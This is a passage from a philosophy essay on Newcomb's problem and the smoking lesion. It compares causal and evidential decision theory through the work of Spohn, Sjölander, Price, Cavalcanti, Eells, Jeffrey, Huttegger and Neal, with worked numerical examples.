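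With backward causation, the box was full yesterday because the chooser takes one box today. A witness would find nothing suspicious. CDT allows this because its formula is defined by what depends causally on the act, regardless of time. Schmidt, whom Neal discusses, argued in 1998 that backward causation is the best way to view any Newcomb problem with a highly accurate predictor, although on Neal's reading Schmidt's own scenario contains no backward causation in the ordinary sense.

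The standard objection to backward causation is the bilking argument. If an act today is supposed to cause an event yesterday, someone could find out whether the event happened and then act to break the connection. For example, a person who sees the million in the box could take both boxes, and a person who sees that the box is empty could take only that one. Michael Dummett replied in 1964 that the argument shows only that an agent cannot coherently believe she affects a past event if she can find out, before acting, whether it happened. *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price 2011) uses this narrower conclusion.

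The opaque box meets Dummett's condition as long as nobody looks inside and tells the chooser. Gibbard and Harper proposed a version that fails the condition because the chooser looks inside before choosing. Viger and colleagues point out that this version allows two new strategies. A cooperative player takes only that box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty, so the predictor cannot be wrong about her. A defiant player does the reverse, so the predictor cannot be right, and no one can guarantee 99 percent accuracy for every kind of player. Any account in which the choice causes the earlier prediction therefore requires the box to be opaque.

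### Setting the act and setting the disposition

Without cheating or backward causation, the chooser might still cause the forecast through something that happens before it. Suppose the predictor detects a disposition, meaning a settled tendency to choose in a certain way. The causal arrows then run as follows:

disposition → choice

disposition → forecast → contents of the box

In causal modelling, an intervention sets one variable from outside and lets only its effects change. An intervention on the choice, such as an impulse implanted after the forecast, leaves the disposition and the box's contents unchanged, so making someone take both boxes this way gains them $1,000. An intervention on the disposition before the forecast changes both the forecast and the choice. With R = 0.99, turning a two-boxer into a one-boxer this way raises their expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,000.

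According to CDT, someone who learns of the game a week before the examination should pay up to $979,000 for a treatment that would turn them into a one-boxer. Once the predictor has filled the box, CDT recommends that they take both boxes if they still can. It remains open whether a person standing in front of the boxes determines only their choice or also the disposition that the predictor detected.

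### Spohn and the early decision

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2012 that causal decision theorists should take one box. As Viger and colleagues present his argument, the person has already decided when the predictor interviews them, and that decision causes both the forecast and the later act, which only carries it out. A rational person is committed to one box all along, and the predictor notices this steady rationality. The million is then an effect of the decision, so a causal decision theorist who evaluates the decision, and not just the physical act, must count it.

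A common cause usually doesn't support one-boxing in this way, because the chooser doesn't decide something like a lesion or the air pressure. Spohn's common cause, however, is the chooser's decision itself. He placed the decision so early because, if the common cause were a state that preceded it, a chooser aware of her own intention could already know what her act would reveal about that state, and the correlation would vanish from her point of view. Spohn conceded that it sounds strange to call someone decided before they have thought about the matter, and he called this the only weak part of his account.

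Viger and colleagues try to fix that weakness by treating a decision as a process that begins at the interview and ends when the chooser takes the boxes. They compare it to a golf swing. The ball has left the club before the follow-through begins, but instructors insist on it because a player cannot produce the first half of a good swing without the second. A golfer with a sore shoulder might reason that finishing the swing after the ball is gone can only hurt her, but if she plans to stop there, she will keep hitting bad shots. Similarly, a chooser who plans to impress the predictor and then take both boxes will show signs of it at the interview.

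On this view, the coherence of a rational person's beliefs, desires and plans over time connects the two halves of the decision. Viger and colleagues test the idea by supposing that the player falls ill after the interview and a friend takes her place. They hold that the friend should take both boxes, because nothing in the friend's mind influenced the prediction. The usual dominance argument applies equally to the player and the friend, which Viger and colleagues regard as a fault in the argument.

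Neal objects that people can reconsider and reach a quite different view, and that the chooser may think of a new argument even after the predictor has filled the box. Viger and colleagues accept that the chooser may change her mind several times, but they say the predictor will have foreseen her final choice. This defends the predictor's accuracy, but it does not show that reconsidering affects what is in the box. Viger and colleagues also concede that the final choice neither puts the million there nor makes the chooser the sort of person the predictor takes for a one-boxer. On their view, it only reveals what sort of person she is, and a two-boxer could accept all of this.

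The golf comparison has the same limit. It shows only that the golfer has an excellent reason to begin a full swing. If she found, with the ball in flight, that she could stop and spare her shoulder, she should stop. Her body may make that impossible, but then she has no decision to make at that moment.

It is also doubtful that coherence favors one-boxing in particular. Viger and colleagues open their paper with a game show whose second contestant is a philosophy student with firm views about dominance. Taking both boxes coheres with her beliefs, and suddenly switching to one box would break with her past. Their argument therefore also needs the premise that a rational person was disposed to take one box from the start, which two-boxers deny.

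The timing of the forecast also matters. Slezak's neurological proposal, which Neal discusses, would detect a decision in the brain's electrical activity 350 to 400 milliseconds before the chooser becomes aware of it. The decision would clearly be under way by then, but Neal finds such a short interval ridiculous because it leaves no time to deliberate after the forecast. At the other extreme, the predictor might make the forecast before the chooser is born. Viger and colleagues reply that even this predictor tracks a causal chain ending in the decision. But the start of that chain is not part of anything the chooser does, so Spohn's reason for counting the million as an effect of the decision no longer applies.

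### The best policy and the best act

Sjölander builds the difference between disposition and act into a formal model. His version of Newcomb's problem has an arrow from a person's decision theory to the prediction, but none from the act to the prediction. The arrow represents the theory's effects on the person that the predictor can detect, such as eye movements, body language or neural activity.

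He judges a theory by the average payoff that would result if a policy-maker made everyone follow it, for example through education. He proves that CDT does at least as well as any theory that prescribes the same act for everyone, as long as people's beliefs are correct and the theory affects payoffs only through people's acts. His model of the smoking lesion meets the second condition, since adopting a decision theory does not alter anyone's genes. His model of Newcomb's problem violates it, because the theory also affects payoffs through the prediction.

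Let Δ be the amount by which making everyone follow CDT instead of EDT would raise the probability of a two-box forecast. Sjölander shows that CDT gives the higher average payoff if Δ is less than K/M, and EDT does if Δ is greater. With the usual prizes (K = $1,000 and M = $1,000,000), EDT is $979,000 ahead if Δ is 0.98, and CDT is $1,000 ahead if Δ is 0. The predictor's observed accuracy doesn't determine Δ. A predictor who relied on people's age and schooling might predict accurately in the current population but fail to notice that a new course had converted everyone to a different decision theory.

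A policy can also involve chance. Suppose a person takes both boxes with probability p, and that this leads the predictor to forecast two boxes with probability q(p). The average payoff is

K × p + M × (1 − q(p))

A small increase in p adds K times that increase to the expected payoff and subtracts M times the resulting increase in q. If the rate at which q rises with p is always below K/M, the best policy is always to take both boxes, and if it is always above K/M, the best policy is always to take one. If the predictor is right with probability R whichever act the person ends up performing, q rises at the constant rate 2R − 1, which exceeds K/M exactly when R exceeds EDT's threshold.

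Sjölander says that the best policy between these extremes is the one at which q rises at the rate K/M. This is true only if q rises more and more steeply as p increases. If q flattens out instead, that policy is the worst one. An example with prizes of $2,000 and $1,000 shows the difference.

| Probability of a two-box forecast | p at which q rises at the rate K/M | Average payoff there | Always one box | Always both boxes |
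|---|---|---|---|---|
| p² | 0.25 | $2,125 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| 2p − p² | 0.75 | $875 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor in the top row reacts weakly to a small probability of two-boxing, so a chooser gains by taking both boxes a quarter of the time, whereas the predictor in the bottom row reacts strongly to even a small probability. A predictor who forecasts whichever act is more likely would be even easier to exploit. With the usual prizes, someone who takes both boxes with probability 0.49 would always find the million and would average $1,000,490. Nozick blocks this strategy by stipulating that the box stays empty for anyone who randomises.

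The best policy can differ from the best act because the forecast depends on p, not on what the person does on the day. Suppose someone follows the policy in the top row and their random draw selects one box. Whatever the box contains, taking both would pay $1,000 more. But if they were the kind of person who overrides the draw at that point, their real p would have been 1 all along, and their average payoff would fall from $2,125 to $1,000. So a causal decision theorist can agree with Sjölander about which policy to teach and still take both boxes when the time comes. Sjölander's standard evaluates policies, and a person facing a box that has already been filled is no longer choosing a policy. FDT does not separate the two choices in this way, because it treats the output of the decision procedure as what is chosen.

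### Price on crystal balls

All of this assumes that people can tell whether a correlation is causal. Price argues that strong enough evidence of a link between act and outcome may itself amount to causal dependence. In his first example, someone must bet on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads wins $100, and a correct bet on tails wins $50. Based on the coin's chances, betting on heads is worth $50 and betting on tails is worth $25. A reliable source with a crystal ball then reveals that when this person bets, the coin lands tails 99 percent of the time. Based on that evidence, betting on heads is worth $1 and betting on tails is worth $49.50.

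David Lewis held that a person's credence should normally match the known chance, but he made an exception for someone with this kind of direct information about the outcome. So Lewis should bet on tails. Price thinks that Lewis, as a follower of CDT, could not endorse this bet if the person were also free not to bet, because the crystal ball's information would then be conditional on an act. This is a smaller problem than it looks, because a person who is almost sure to accept a free bet has an unconditional credence in tails of almost 0.99. CDT will also recommend tails unless the person thinks they are at least 66 percent likely to decline.

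Price's version with boxes is a harder case for CDT. The chooser decides today, and tomorrow the opaque box will contain $1,000,000 if a fair coin tossed at midnight lands tails. The crystal ball shows that the coin lands tails in 99 percent of cases where people take one box and heads in 99 percent of cases where they take both. If the chance of tails stays at one half whatever the chooser does, CDT recommends taking both boxes, while the evidence strongly favours taking one. Lewis set aside cases in which an agent seems to have foreknowledge of chance events, and wrote that he had no firm views about them.

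To resolve the conflict, Price borrows an idea from Ned Hall, who regards chance as an expert on what to believe given all the evidence. On that view, tails is more likely given one-boxing, so the coin is not fair in the ordinary sense. The chooser can therefore raise the chance of tails by taking one box, and raising the chance of something looks very much like causing it. Price's general definition is that an outcome depends causally on an act if an ideally informed agent, while deciding whether to perform the act, would treat it as changing the outcome's probability. Newcomb's problem then involves backward causation whenever the evidential link is genuine from the chooser's own point of view, and in those cases CDT recommends one box. Price accepts that others may keep the ordinary meaning of "cause", but thinks they should then admit that CDT has exceptions.

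Price uses a test to avoid the absurd result that, under this definition, smokers could cause themselves to lack a gene by abstaining. If people are assigned at random to smoke or abstain, the correlation with the gene disappears, so for someone deciding freely, the choice to smoke was never real evidence of the gene. If people are assigned at random to take one box or two, a seer who perceives the future will still be right, but a more realistic predictor, who works from what people are like before the assignment, will fail. Price recommends taking both boxes when facing the more realistic predictor.

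That concession brings Price surprisingly close to the two-boxers. The test is essentially a randomised trial, which scientists already use to look for causes, so a causal decision theorist who saw the correlation survive one would have good reason to suspect some influence from the chooser. But the correlation could also survive without any such influence if the predictor could work out in advance what the randomising device would do, because the choice and the prediction would then have a common cause. Price accepts that nobody can be certain of having excluded a hidden common cause.

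The remaining disagreement is about a correlation that survives every such test even though the act, in the ordinary sense of causation, causes nothing. Price challenges two-boxers to explain why causation in that sense should guide choice at all. They can answer that they want to bring the money about, not merely to expect it. He would reply that there is nothing left for "bringing about" to mean here. Each side is then relying on a notion of causation that the other rejects.

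### A quantum version

Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, looks for such a correlation in physics. In his game, Alice in Amsterdam has a long row of sealed boxes, each with a red and a green button. Pressing a button releases a marble of that colour marked +1 or −1. Charlie, in Brisbane, has a matching row and presses his buttons at random at the same moments. For each pair of boxes the host multiplies the two numbers, and he then averages the products separately for each combination of colours. With Alice's colour first, the final score is

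F = (red, red) + (red, green) + (green, red) − (green, green)

If Alice plays, she receives $1,000,000 when F exceeds 2.8 and nothing otherwise. She can also decline to play and collect $1,000.

Suppose that every box already contains a numbered marble of each colour, and that the numbers have no connection with which buttons the players press. Call Alice's numbers in one pair of boxes a and a′, for red and green, and Charlie's b and b′. The pair contributes

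a(b + b′) + a′(b − b′)

Since b and b′ are each +1 or −1, one of the brackets is zero and the other is +2 or −2. The total is therefore +2 or −2 for every pair, and the average over many pairs cannot exceed 2. Quantum mechanics predicts up to 2√2, or about 2.83, when the "boxes" are measurements on pairs of entangled particles, and experiments routinely exceed 2. The core of Bell's theorem is that an ordinary common cause, like the one that explains why barometer readings correlate with storms, cannot produce these correlations.

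The right decision under CDT depends on what does produce them. Cavalcanti considers four hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | CDT's decision, according to Cavalcanti |
|---|---|
| The correlations have no causal explanation | Decline |
| One measurement influences the other at a distance | Play |
| An earlier state fixes both the numbers and the button presses | Decline |
| The choice of button influences the earlier state | Play |

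Superdeterminism, the third hypothesis, has the structure of Newcomb's problem. The particle source prepares numbers that suit the buttons people will press. CDT holds those numbers fixed while varying the buttons. On that assumption, F will be about 2 at most, so CDT recommends taking the $1,000, although almost everyone who plays wins.

The verdict on the first hypothesis is open to doubt because it assumes that if Alice's choice does not influence Charlie's result, the chances of their two results must be independent once the causal facts are settled. A causal decision theorist could instead accept joint chances that are not the product of the separate chances. Charlie's results on their own have the same odds whichever button Alice presses, so she influences nothing in Brisbane, but F depends on how her results and his match up. CDT would recommend playing if it used the joint chances.

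Few physicists take superdeterminism seriously, and Cavalcanti agrees that its credibility is very low, but he argues that any credence ε above zero causes a problem for CDT. The expected value of F under CDT is at most 2ε + 2√2 × (1 − ε), which is below 2√2, so the host can set the winning score between that bound and 2√2. But Alice's prize depends on the probability of passing the winning score, not on the expected value of F. If superdeterminism is true of all the boxes or none, that probability is about 1 − ε for a long enough row, and CDT recommends playing unless ε exceeds 0.999.

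The host can still change the prizes so that Alice loses money by following CDT. If declining pays $999,000, a follower of CDT with an ε of 0.002 values playing at about $998,000 and declines, while a follower of EDT plays and almost always collects $1,000 more. So Cavalcanti is right that CDT recommends betting against quantum mechanics in some feasible games. But with such a small ε, Alice loses only a tiny fraction of the prize. She would lose most of a million dollars only if she gave superdeterminism far more credence.

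## Common causes that act through desires and beliefs

In the smoking lesion problem, smoking doesn't affect the lesion, so anyone who wants EDT to permit smoking must show that it isn't evidence of the lesion either for the person choosing. The tickle defence is an attempt to show this. If the lesion makes people smoke, it presumably does so by giving them a craving (the "tickle"), and someone who notices the craving already has the evidence of the lesion that smoking would provide. In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), Ellery Eells developed this idea into a general defence of EDT and claimed that his account gives the same prescriptions as the dominance principle and CDT.

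### What the smoker already knows

This example uses invented numbers to show how the defence works. Half the population has the lesion. The probability of cancer is 0.8 with the lesion and 0.1 without it, and the probability of a craving is 0.9 with the lesion and 0.2 without it. The lesion affects smoking only through the craving: people smoke with probability 0.8 if they have the craving and 0.1 if they don't. In a population of 2,000, the expected numbers are as follows.

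| | Smokers | Smokers with cancer | Abstainers | Abstainers with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craving | 880 | 592 (67%) | 220 | 148 (67%) |
| No craving | 90 | 16 (18%) | 810 | 144 (18%) |
| Everyone | 970 | 608 (63%) | 1,030 | 292 (28%) |

In the population as a whole, 63 percent of smokers get cancer and only 28 percent of abstainers. But among people with the craving, the rate is 67 percent whether they smoke or not. The craving screens off smoking from cancer:

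P(cancer | smoking and craving) = P(cancer | craving)

The craving can screen off smoking from the lesion because the lesion affects smoking only through the craving. The common cause is still the lesion, not the craving.

As before, let smoking add one unit and cancer subtract ten. For a chooser who knows only the bottom row, the evidential score is −5.3 for smoking and −2.8 for abstaining, so EDT recommends abstaining. For a chooser who has noticed the craving, the scores are −5.7 for smoking and −6.7 for abstaining, so EDT recommends smoking, by the same one-unit margin as CDT. The craving is evidence of cancer, but once the chooser has noticed it, abstaining is not evidence of a lower chance of cancer.

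Neal finds the defence "perhaps too clever". He doubts that it explains why nearly everyone thinks smoking is the right choice, and suspects that people reason causally and that defenders of EDT add the tickle afterwards. He may be right about people's psychology, but the defence works as long as EDT reaches the right answer. Ahmed, who defends EDT, has a different reservation, which Neal shares: if the chooser can feel the tickle, EDT and CDT agree, so the case no longer tests either theory.

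### Choosers who misread themselves

The defence works only if the chooser is very sure about the craving. Someone who feels drawn to cigarettes might be 90 percent sure that the feeling is the craving in question and not ordinary curiosity. Smoking would raise that credence to about 99 percent and abstaining would lower it to 67 percent, so the act is still evidence about the craving. The probability of cancer is 0.67 given smoking and 0.51 given abstaining, and EDT recommends abstaining. It recommends smoking only when the chooser is more than about 94 percent sure of the craving. If cancer were a thousand times as bad as smoking is pleasant, that threshold would be about 99.95 percent.

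Lewis made this kind of objection in 1981. He granted that a fully rational agent who knows their own mind never faces a Newcomb problem, but he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Such a person "may very well be in a moderate Newcomb problem" if something besides beliefs and desires influences their choices, or if they can't quite tell how strong those beliefs and desires are.

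Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, answers that every decision theory makes demands that real people fail to meet. A follower of CDT, for instance, must weigh every relevant hypothesis about what causes what. Huttegger would rather compare the best versions of CDT and EDT, used by agents who can supply the inputs. EDT's inputs include how much the agent values smoking, so an agent who can apply the theory has some access to their own desires.

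This is a fair reply to the charge that EDT demands too much, but in the lesion case EDT still demands more than CDT. A follower of CDT who knows that smoking is harmless and pleasant can decide to smoke without knowing whether they have the craving, while a follower of EDT needs accurate self-knowledge to reach the same decision.

### From cravings to reasons

A craving is an unlikely common cause in Newcomb's problem, where everyone wants the money. Eells therefore generalised the tickle to a "metatickle", a proposition about the agent's own beliefs and desires. He assumed that a common cause can make a rational agent act in a certain way only by giving them beliefs and desires that make the act look best, and that the agent believes this. An agent who knows their own beliefs and desires then learns nothing more about the common cause from the act. This knowledge screens off the forecast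 from the choice, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

Ahmed has applied a simpler version of this idea to Shafir and Tversky's experiment, in which a computer program supposedly predicted the participants' choices. As Neal reports, Ahmed speculates that participants thought the program detected their initial inclinations. They could have noticed an inclination before choosing, and taking both boxes would then have been the right choice under EDT, so the experiment would not have been a genuine Newcomb problem. Neal sees little reason to believe that participants thought of the program this way.

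Eells's original argument also relied on the causal assumption that once the common cause is known, its effects no longer carry information about each other. Eells and Sober (1986), in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, defend EDT without this assumption. They say their assumptions are about the nature of rational deliberation and are weak enough to give EDT a strong justification.

### Deliberation that never settles

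A chooser's beliefs can change during deliberation, so it matters when the chooser acquires the metatickle. Jeffrey held that the relevant beliefs are those the chooser has at the end of deliberation. At the start, leaning towards taking only one box may be evidence that the opaque box contains a million dollars. By the end, on his view, the chooser's final beliefs and desires already contain all the evidence that the act could provide.

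Skyrms showed that a follower of EDT might never reach that point. As in the Hoboken example, the chooser keeps shifting towards whichever act currently scores higher, but here the scores are EDT's. The correlation between act and forecast weakens as the chooser becomes surer of either act, and vanishes at certainty. To put invented numbers on this, let x be the chooser's credence that they will take both boxes, and let the probability of the million given one-boxing exceed its probability given two-boxing by

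3.2 × x × (1 − x)

At x = 0.5 the gap is 0.8, as with a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time. With the usual prizes, EDT favours one box when the gap is more than 0.001, which is true when x lies between about 0.0003 and 0.9997. Anyone who starts in that range moves towards one-boxing and stops when they are 99.97 percent sure of it. If they became any surer, the gap would fall below 0.001 and two-boxing would score higher, so they would move back. Skyrms described such a chooser as almost sure of taking one box but "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

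Huttegger thinks the chooser in Skyrms's model stops deliberating too soon. When two acts have the same score, the choice can still carry information about the box, so the chooser can learn more by deliberating further. In Huttegger's model, the correlation keeps shrinking even while the chooser is undecided. The chooser may move towards taking one box at first, but once the correlation is small enough, they move towards taking both and end up certain of doing so.

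The model shows that EDT leads to two-boxing if reflection removes enough of the correlation, and with the usual prizes it must remove nearly all of it. A gap that starts at 0.8 has to shrink by 99.875 percent before the chooser switches to two-boxing. Huttegger does not claim that reflection always removes enough. It will fall short if the chooser believes that the predictor knows more than they do about how they make decisions.

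Huttegger says that a person acts with integrity if their choice depends only on their credences, their values and a decision rule that they regard as correct. He claims that EDT and CDT can conflict only for people who doubt their own integrity. Frank Ramsey had made a bolder claim, that from the agent's point of view a present choice is never evidence about the past. Huttegger's narrower claim is easier to believe, but it leaves out a natural reading of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor has a scan of someone's brain and might well know things about their decision-making that the person can't learn by introspection.

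### Jeffrey's ratifiability test

Jeffrey's own repair, in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, is a ratifiability test that uses EDT's scores instead of the CDT scores used in the earlier version. The test distinguishes deciding on an act from performing it. The chooser supposes that they have made a final decision, then asks whether carrying it out has a higher evidential score than doing something else.

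Suppose the predictor forecasts decisions with 90 percent accuracy but cannot foresee a slip of the hand. If the agent decides to take one box, the probability of the million is 0.9 whichever act follows. Taking one box then has an expected value of $900,000 and taking both has $901,000, so one-boxing isn't ratifiable. If the agent decides to take both, the expected values are $100,000 for one box and $101,000 for both, so two-boxing is ratifiable. Ratifiability also favours smoking in the lesion case if the lesion correlates only with the decision, because the act then adds no information about the lesion.

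Bas van Fraassen found a case in which slips do carry information. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, describes it as a prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both inform. The prisoners expect to decide alike. Each also thinks he may fail to carry out his decision, and that if he slips, the other probably will too.

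Suppose a prisoner receives $1,000,000 if the other stays silent and an extra $1,000 if he informs. Suppose also that their decisions match with probability 0.9 and that the two prisoners always slip together. If he decides to stay silent, actually staying silent scores $900,000. Informing by mistake scores only $101,000, because the other prisoner would have slipped too. Silence is therefore ratifiable, and by the same reasoning informing is not. EDT assigns these same scores in Newcomb's problem without the ratifiability test, so the test makes no difference here.

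Armendt uses the case to argue against Eells's defence, since knowing one's beliefs and desires does not reveal whether one will slip. Eells and Sober reply that the chooser should regard the direction of a slip as random. If people think their acts will fit the correlation whatever they decide, they shouldn't regard their situation as one that calls for rational decision. Armendt accepts this only for extreme cases, and the lesion example suggests he is right.

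Suppose that four in five people with the craving decide to smoke. Among people with the lesion who decide to abstain, the lesion makes a few smoke anyway. Everyone else does what they decided. With the original payoffs, EDT recommends that a person with the craving abstain only if the lesion overrides more than half of these decisions to abstain. But if cancer is a thousand times as bad as smoking is pleasant, EDT recommends abstaining even if the lesion overrides only 1 percent of them. A person who carries out 99 in 100 of their decisions still has good reason to decide rationally.

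Ratifiability can also conflict with CDT when there are more than two options. Armendt discusses an example from Eells and William Harper in which a very accurate predictor has forecast whether the chooser will take option C.

| | Forecast: C | Forecast: not C |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 5 | 1 |
| Option B | 2 | 3 |
| Option C | 4 | 2 |

Only B is ratifiable. Someone who has decided on A expects a forecast of "not C" and would do better with B, while someone who has decided on C expects a forecast of C and would do better with A. Yet B can have the lowest CDT score. If the chooser's credence in a forecast of C is 0.6, the scores are 3.4 for A, 2.4 for B and 3.2 for C. EDT on its own favours C, which brings almost 4 on average.

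Eells and Harper think B is correct. Armendt thinks that this chooser should take A, and that being content with a decision afterwards is pleasant but doesn't make it right. One could object that deciding on A should lower the chooser's credence that C was forecast, and so lower A's score. Armendt agrees that choosers should use what they learn while deliberating, but he thinks they should do so by applying CDT to their new credences, and he doubts that every plausible course of deliberation ends at B.

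### A lesion that affects the decision rule

In all the lesion cases so far, the lesion produces a craving or a slip. A lesion might instead influence how people reason about such cases, so that those who have it tend to follow CDT and those who lack it tend to follow EDT. The perfectly accurate lesion in the earlier section had to work roughly this way, but an imperfect one could too.

The earlier numbers can also describe a case in which the lesion affects which decision rule people follow, rather than whether they crave cigarettes. Ninety percent of people with the lesion and 20 percent of people without it follow CDT, the rest follow EDT, and all of them do what their rule recommends. Smokers then have a 67 percent chance of cancer and abstainers an 18 percent chance. Everyone wants to smoke equally, so a craving is not evidence of the lesion. For someone who won't know which rule they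 follow until they decide, EDT scores smoking at −5.7 and abstaining at −1.8, and so recommends abstaining. CDT still recommends smoking.

Eells denied that a common cause could affect which decision rule rational people use. He argued that their rationality already settles the rule, so a lesion could affect only their beliefs and desires. Neal objects that this requires everyone involved to have worked out the correct decision theory and made no mistake. Careful people have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for decades, and the PhilPapers survey found enough decision theorists on each side that at least a fifth of them are wrong whichever answer is right. Even a perfectly rational chooser can know that the statistics come from people who aren't perfectly rational.

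Ahmed objects, in a 2014 book that Neal quotes, that a realistic lesion would also promote smoking among people who have never heard of the correlation. EDT and CDT recommend the same choice for those people, so a difference in decision rules could not explain why those with the lesion smoke more. The lesion must work in some other way, and Ahmed concludes that it is absurd to think it works through the decision rule.

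Neal accepts this reasoning for the version Ahmed has in mind, but describes a world in which everyone is aware of the correlation. At one time, everyone there mistakenly believed that smoking correlated with cancer without causing it. Everyone wanted to smoke but wanted much more to avoid cancer. Some smoked and others refrained. Later research found that smokers did get cancer more often by then, but a trial that randomly assigned people to smoke or abstain found no difference in cancer rates. Interviews showed that smokers and abstainers had the same beliefs and desires.

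The only remaining explanation seems to be that cancer and the decision rule people follow have a common cause. Belief in a correlation between smoking and cancer, though false at first, could then have produced that correlation. Before anyone held the belief, followers of both theories would have smoked, so a gene that influenced both reasoning and cancer would have produced no correlation between smoking and cancer. Once people believed in the correlation, followers of EDT would have stopped smoking, and the correlation would have appeared.

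Neal admits that the story is implausible, but thinks it is not much more implausible than the usual story about a lesion. That seems right, and it is enough to answer the objection that the story is absurd. The story is also closer to Newcomb's problem than the craving version, because the people in it have the same beliefs and desires and differ only in what they conclude from them.

### Whether to smoke when the rule is the symptom

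Neal thinks a person in this world should smoke. He asks the reader to imagine noticing that people who seem rational get cancer more often than people who seem irrational, perhaps because one gene affects both thinking and cancer. Trying to avoid cancer by doing something one considers irrational would be odd, and Neal wonders whether it is even coherent. He takes the same view of the lesion that affects decision rules. A smoker who gets cancer can say that the lesion caused it and that abstaining would not have helped.

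He concedes that one familiar argument against abstainers is weaker in the new case. In the craving case, a smoker can tell abstainers that they gave up a pleasure for nothing and could have done better. In the new case, from the smoker's point of view, abstainers without the lesion also lack the clear-headedness that comes with it, so they could have done better only by an unusual effort of reasoning.

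An evidential decision theorist can reverse Neal's comparison by saying that the lesion damages people's reasoning as well as their health, and that healthy people abstain because they think clearly. Each side can describe itself as the rational one, so the comparison gives neither a reason to change its rule. Neal's remaining argument is that smoking causes no harm, which the evidential decision theorist already accepts but does not regard as decisive.

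Neal also asks how someone who would abstain here can explain away the intuition that one should smoke in the craving case. They can appeal to the tickle defence. A person who has noticed the craving faces a 67 percent risk whether or not they smoke. In the new case, the risk given the person's evidence is 67 percent if they smoke and 18 percent if they abstain. EDT treats the cases differently because the evidence differs. People who would smoke in both cases may have a causal intuition that EDT can't accommodate, but smoking in the craving case doesn't by itself commit anyone to that intuition.

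Another possible answer is that the rule can serve as the tickle. Someone who has followed EDT for years, and is certain of it, already knows that their risk of cancer is about 18 percent. If the lesion affects smoking only through the rule, then smoking on this occasion would not raise that risk, and EDT recommends smoking. But then the abstainers in Neal's story must either be unsure of their rule or apply EDT to the population's statistics without considering what they already know about themselves. If all of them became more reflective, they would smoke, and the correlation would disappear.

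This answer is especially awkward for Ahmed. In discussing the prisoner's dilemma, he argues that two people may share a mechanism of deliberation whose result neither can know before deciding. Knowing their initial beliefs, desires and inclinations would not screen off one person's choice from the other's. Neal finds it odd that Ahmed allows a common cause to work through deliberation there but not in the lesion case. If a chooser can discover their rule only by deciding, smoking remains evidence of the lesion, and EDT recommends abstaining. If they can know it beforehand, EDT permits smoking, but it also recommends taking two boxes to someone who knows their own rule and faces a predictor whose scan detects only that rule.

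## Predictions made from the group a person belongs to

A predictor can use the group a person belongs to, without examining the person's mind. Philosophy students probably differ from other people in how much they like popcorn and how well they play backgammon, and it would be a strange coincidence if they did not also differ in how often they take both boxes. Neal designs a predictor that uses such differences. He is responding to Ahmed, who called Newcomb's problem a science-fictional situation that no real person will ever face, and to Bermúdez, who challenged people who take the problem seriously to describe a real case in full.

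### How the predictor works

The predictor sorts people into groups by traits that are easy to check, such as birthplace, height, brain volume and whether they have taken a philosophy course. For each group, it needs the group's share of the population and the proportion of its members who take one box. It then decides how often to predict that a member of the group will take one box.

Neal's simplest example divides a population into two groups. Group A is 80 percent of the population, and 5 percent of its members take one box. Group B is the other 20 percent, and 55 percent of its members take one box. The numbers for 1,000 people are as follows.

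| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 760 |
| Group B | 110 | 90 |
| Everyone | 150 | 850 |

The obvious rule is to forecast two boxes for everyone in A and one box for everyone in B. The predictor is then right about 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73.3 percent) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89.4 percent). To make these accuracies equal, it must also forecast one box for some members of A, whom it picks at random. If it does so with probability p, the accuracies are equal when

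(110 + 40p)/150 = 760(1 − p)/850

The solution is p = 0.139, which makes each side 0.770. This is the highest accuracy the predictor can achieve for both kinds of chooser at once with these two groups.

The random forecasts are needed only to meet the usual stipulation that R is the same for both acts. They lower the predictor's skill from 0.63 to 0.54, but EDT still recommends one box, since a skill of 0.001 is enough for that. They can also look perverse. Suppose a tenth of the population belongs to a group in which 40 percent take one box, and nobody outside the group ever does. The highest accuracy the predictor can have for both acts equally is then 0.94. To reach it, the predictor must forecast one box for 94 percent of the group, even though most members take both.

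The one-boxing rates are hard to find out, because what people say they would do with an imaginary million may differ from what they would do with a real one. Neal's predictor therefore starts by deceiving a sample of people. It tells them that they face a real Newcomb problem with a predictor of some stated accuracy, and it bribes others to pose as satisfied past participants. If the sample's choices don't allow that accuracy, the predictor tries again with a lower figure, until it reaches one it can achieve. It can then make a true claim to later participants and support it with a real record.

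Neal concedes that the search might never find a suitable accuracy above 0.5005, but he thinks this unlikely. The limited evidence supports his view. Shafir and Tversky reported that a simple rule, applied to their participants' earlier answers, would have identified 70 percent of the one-boxers and 71 percent of the two-boxers. But they chose the rule using the same 40 people, so it would probably be less accurate for new participants.

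### What choosers know about their group

With the same predictor and the same accuracy, EDT's recommendation depends on what the chooser knows.

| The chooser | Chance of the million, one box | Chance of the million, both boxes | EDT score, one box | EDT score, both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| knows they are in A and how the predictor treats A | 0.139 | 0.139 | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| knows they are in B and how the predictor treats B | 1 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
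| doesn't know their group | 0.770 | 0.230 | $770,000 | $231,000 |

Someone who knows they are in A knows that the predictor predicts one-boxing for a randomly chosen 13.9 percent of A's members. Their own choice gives them no further evidence about the prediction, so EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. Group membership plays the same role here as the craving in the tickle defence.

For someone who doesn't know their group, taking one box is evidence of being in B, where everyone finds the million. B contains 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73 percent) but only 90 of the 850 two-boxers (11 percent). Under CDT, the probability of the million is the same for both choices, 0.8 × 0.139 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.311, so the expected value is $311,000 for one-boxing and $312,000 for two-boxing.

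People rarely know their brain volume or which variant of a gene they carry, so this ignorance is more plausible for groups based on those traits than for groups based on age or birthplace. The ignorance also doesn't have to be complete. If a chooser has some evidence about their group but still thinks the one-boxing rates of 5 and 55 percent apply to them, EDT recommends taking one box unless they are more than about 99.94 percent sure of being in B or 99.99 percent sure of being in A.

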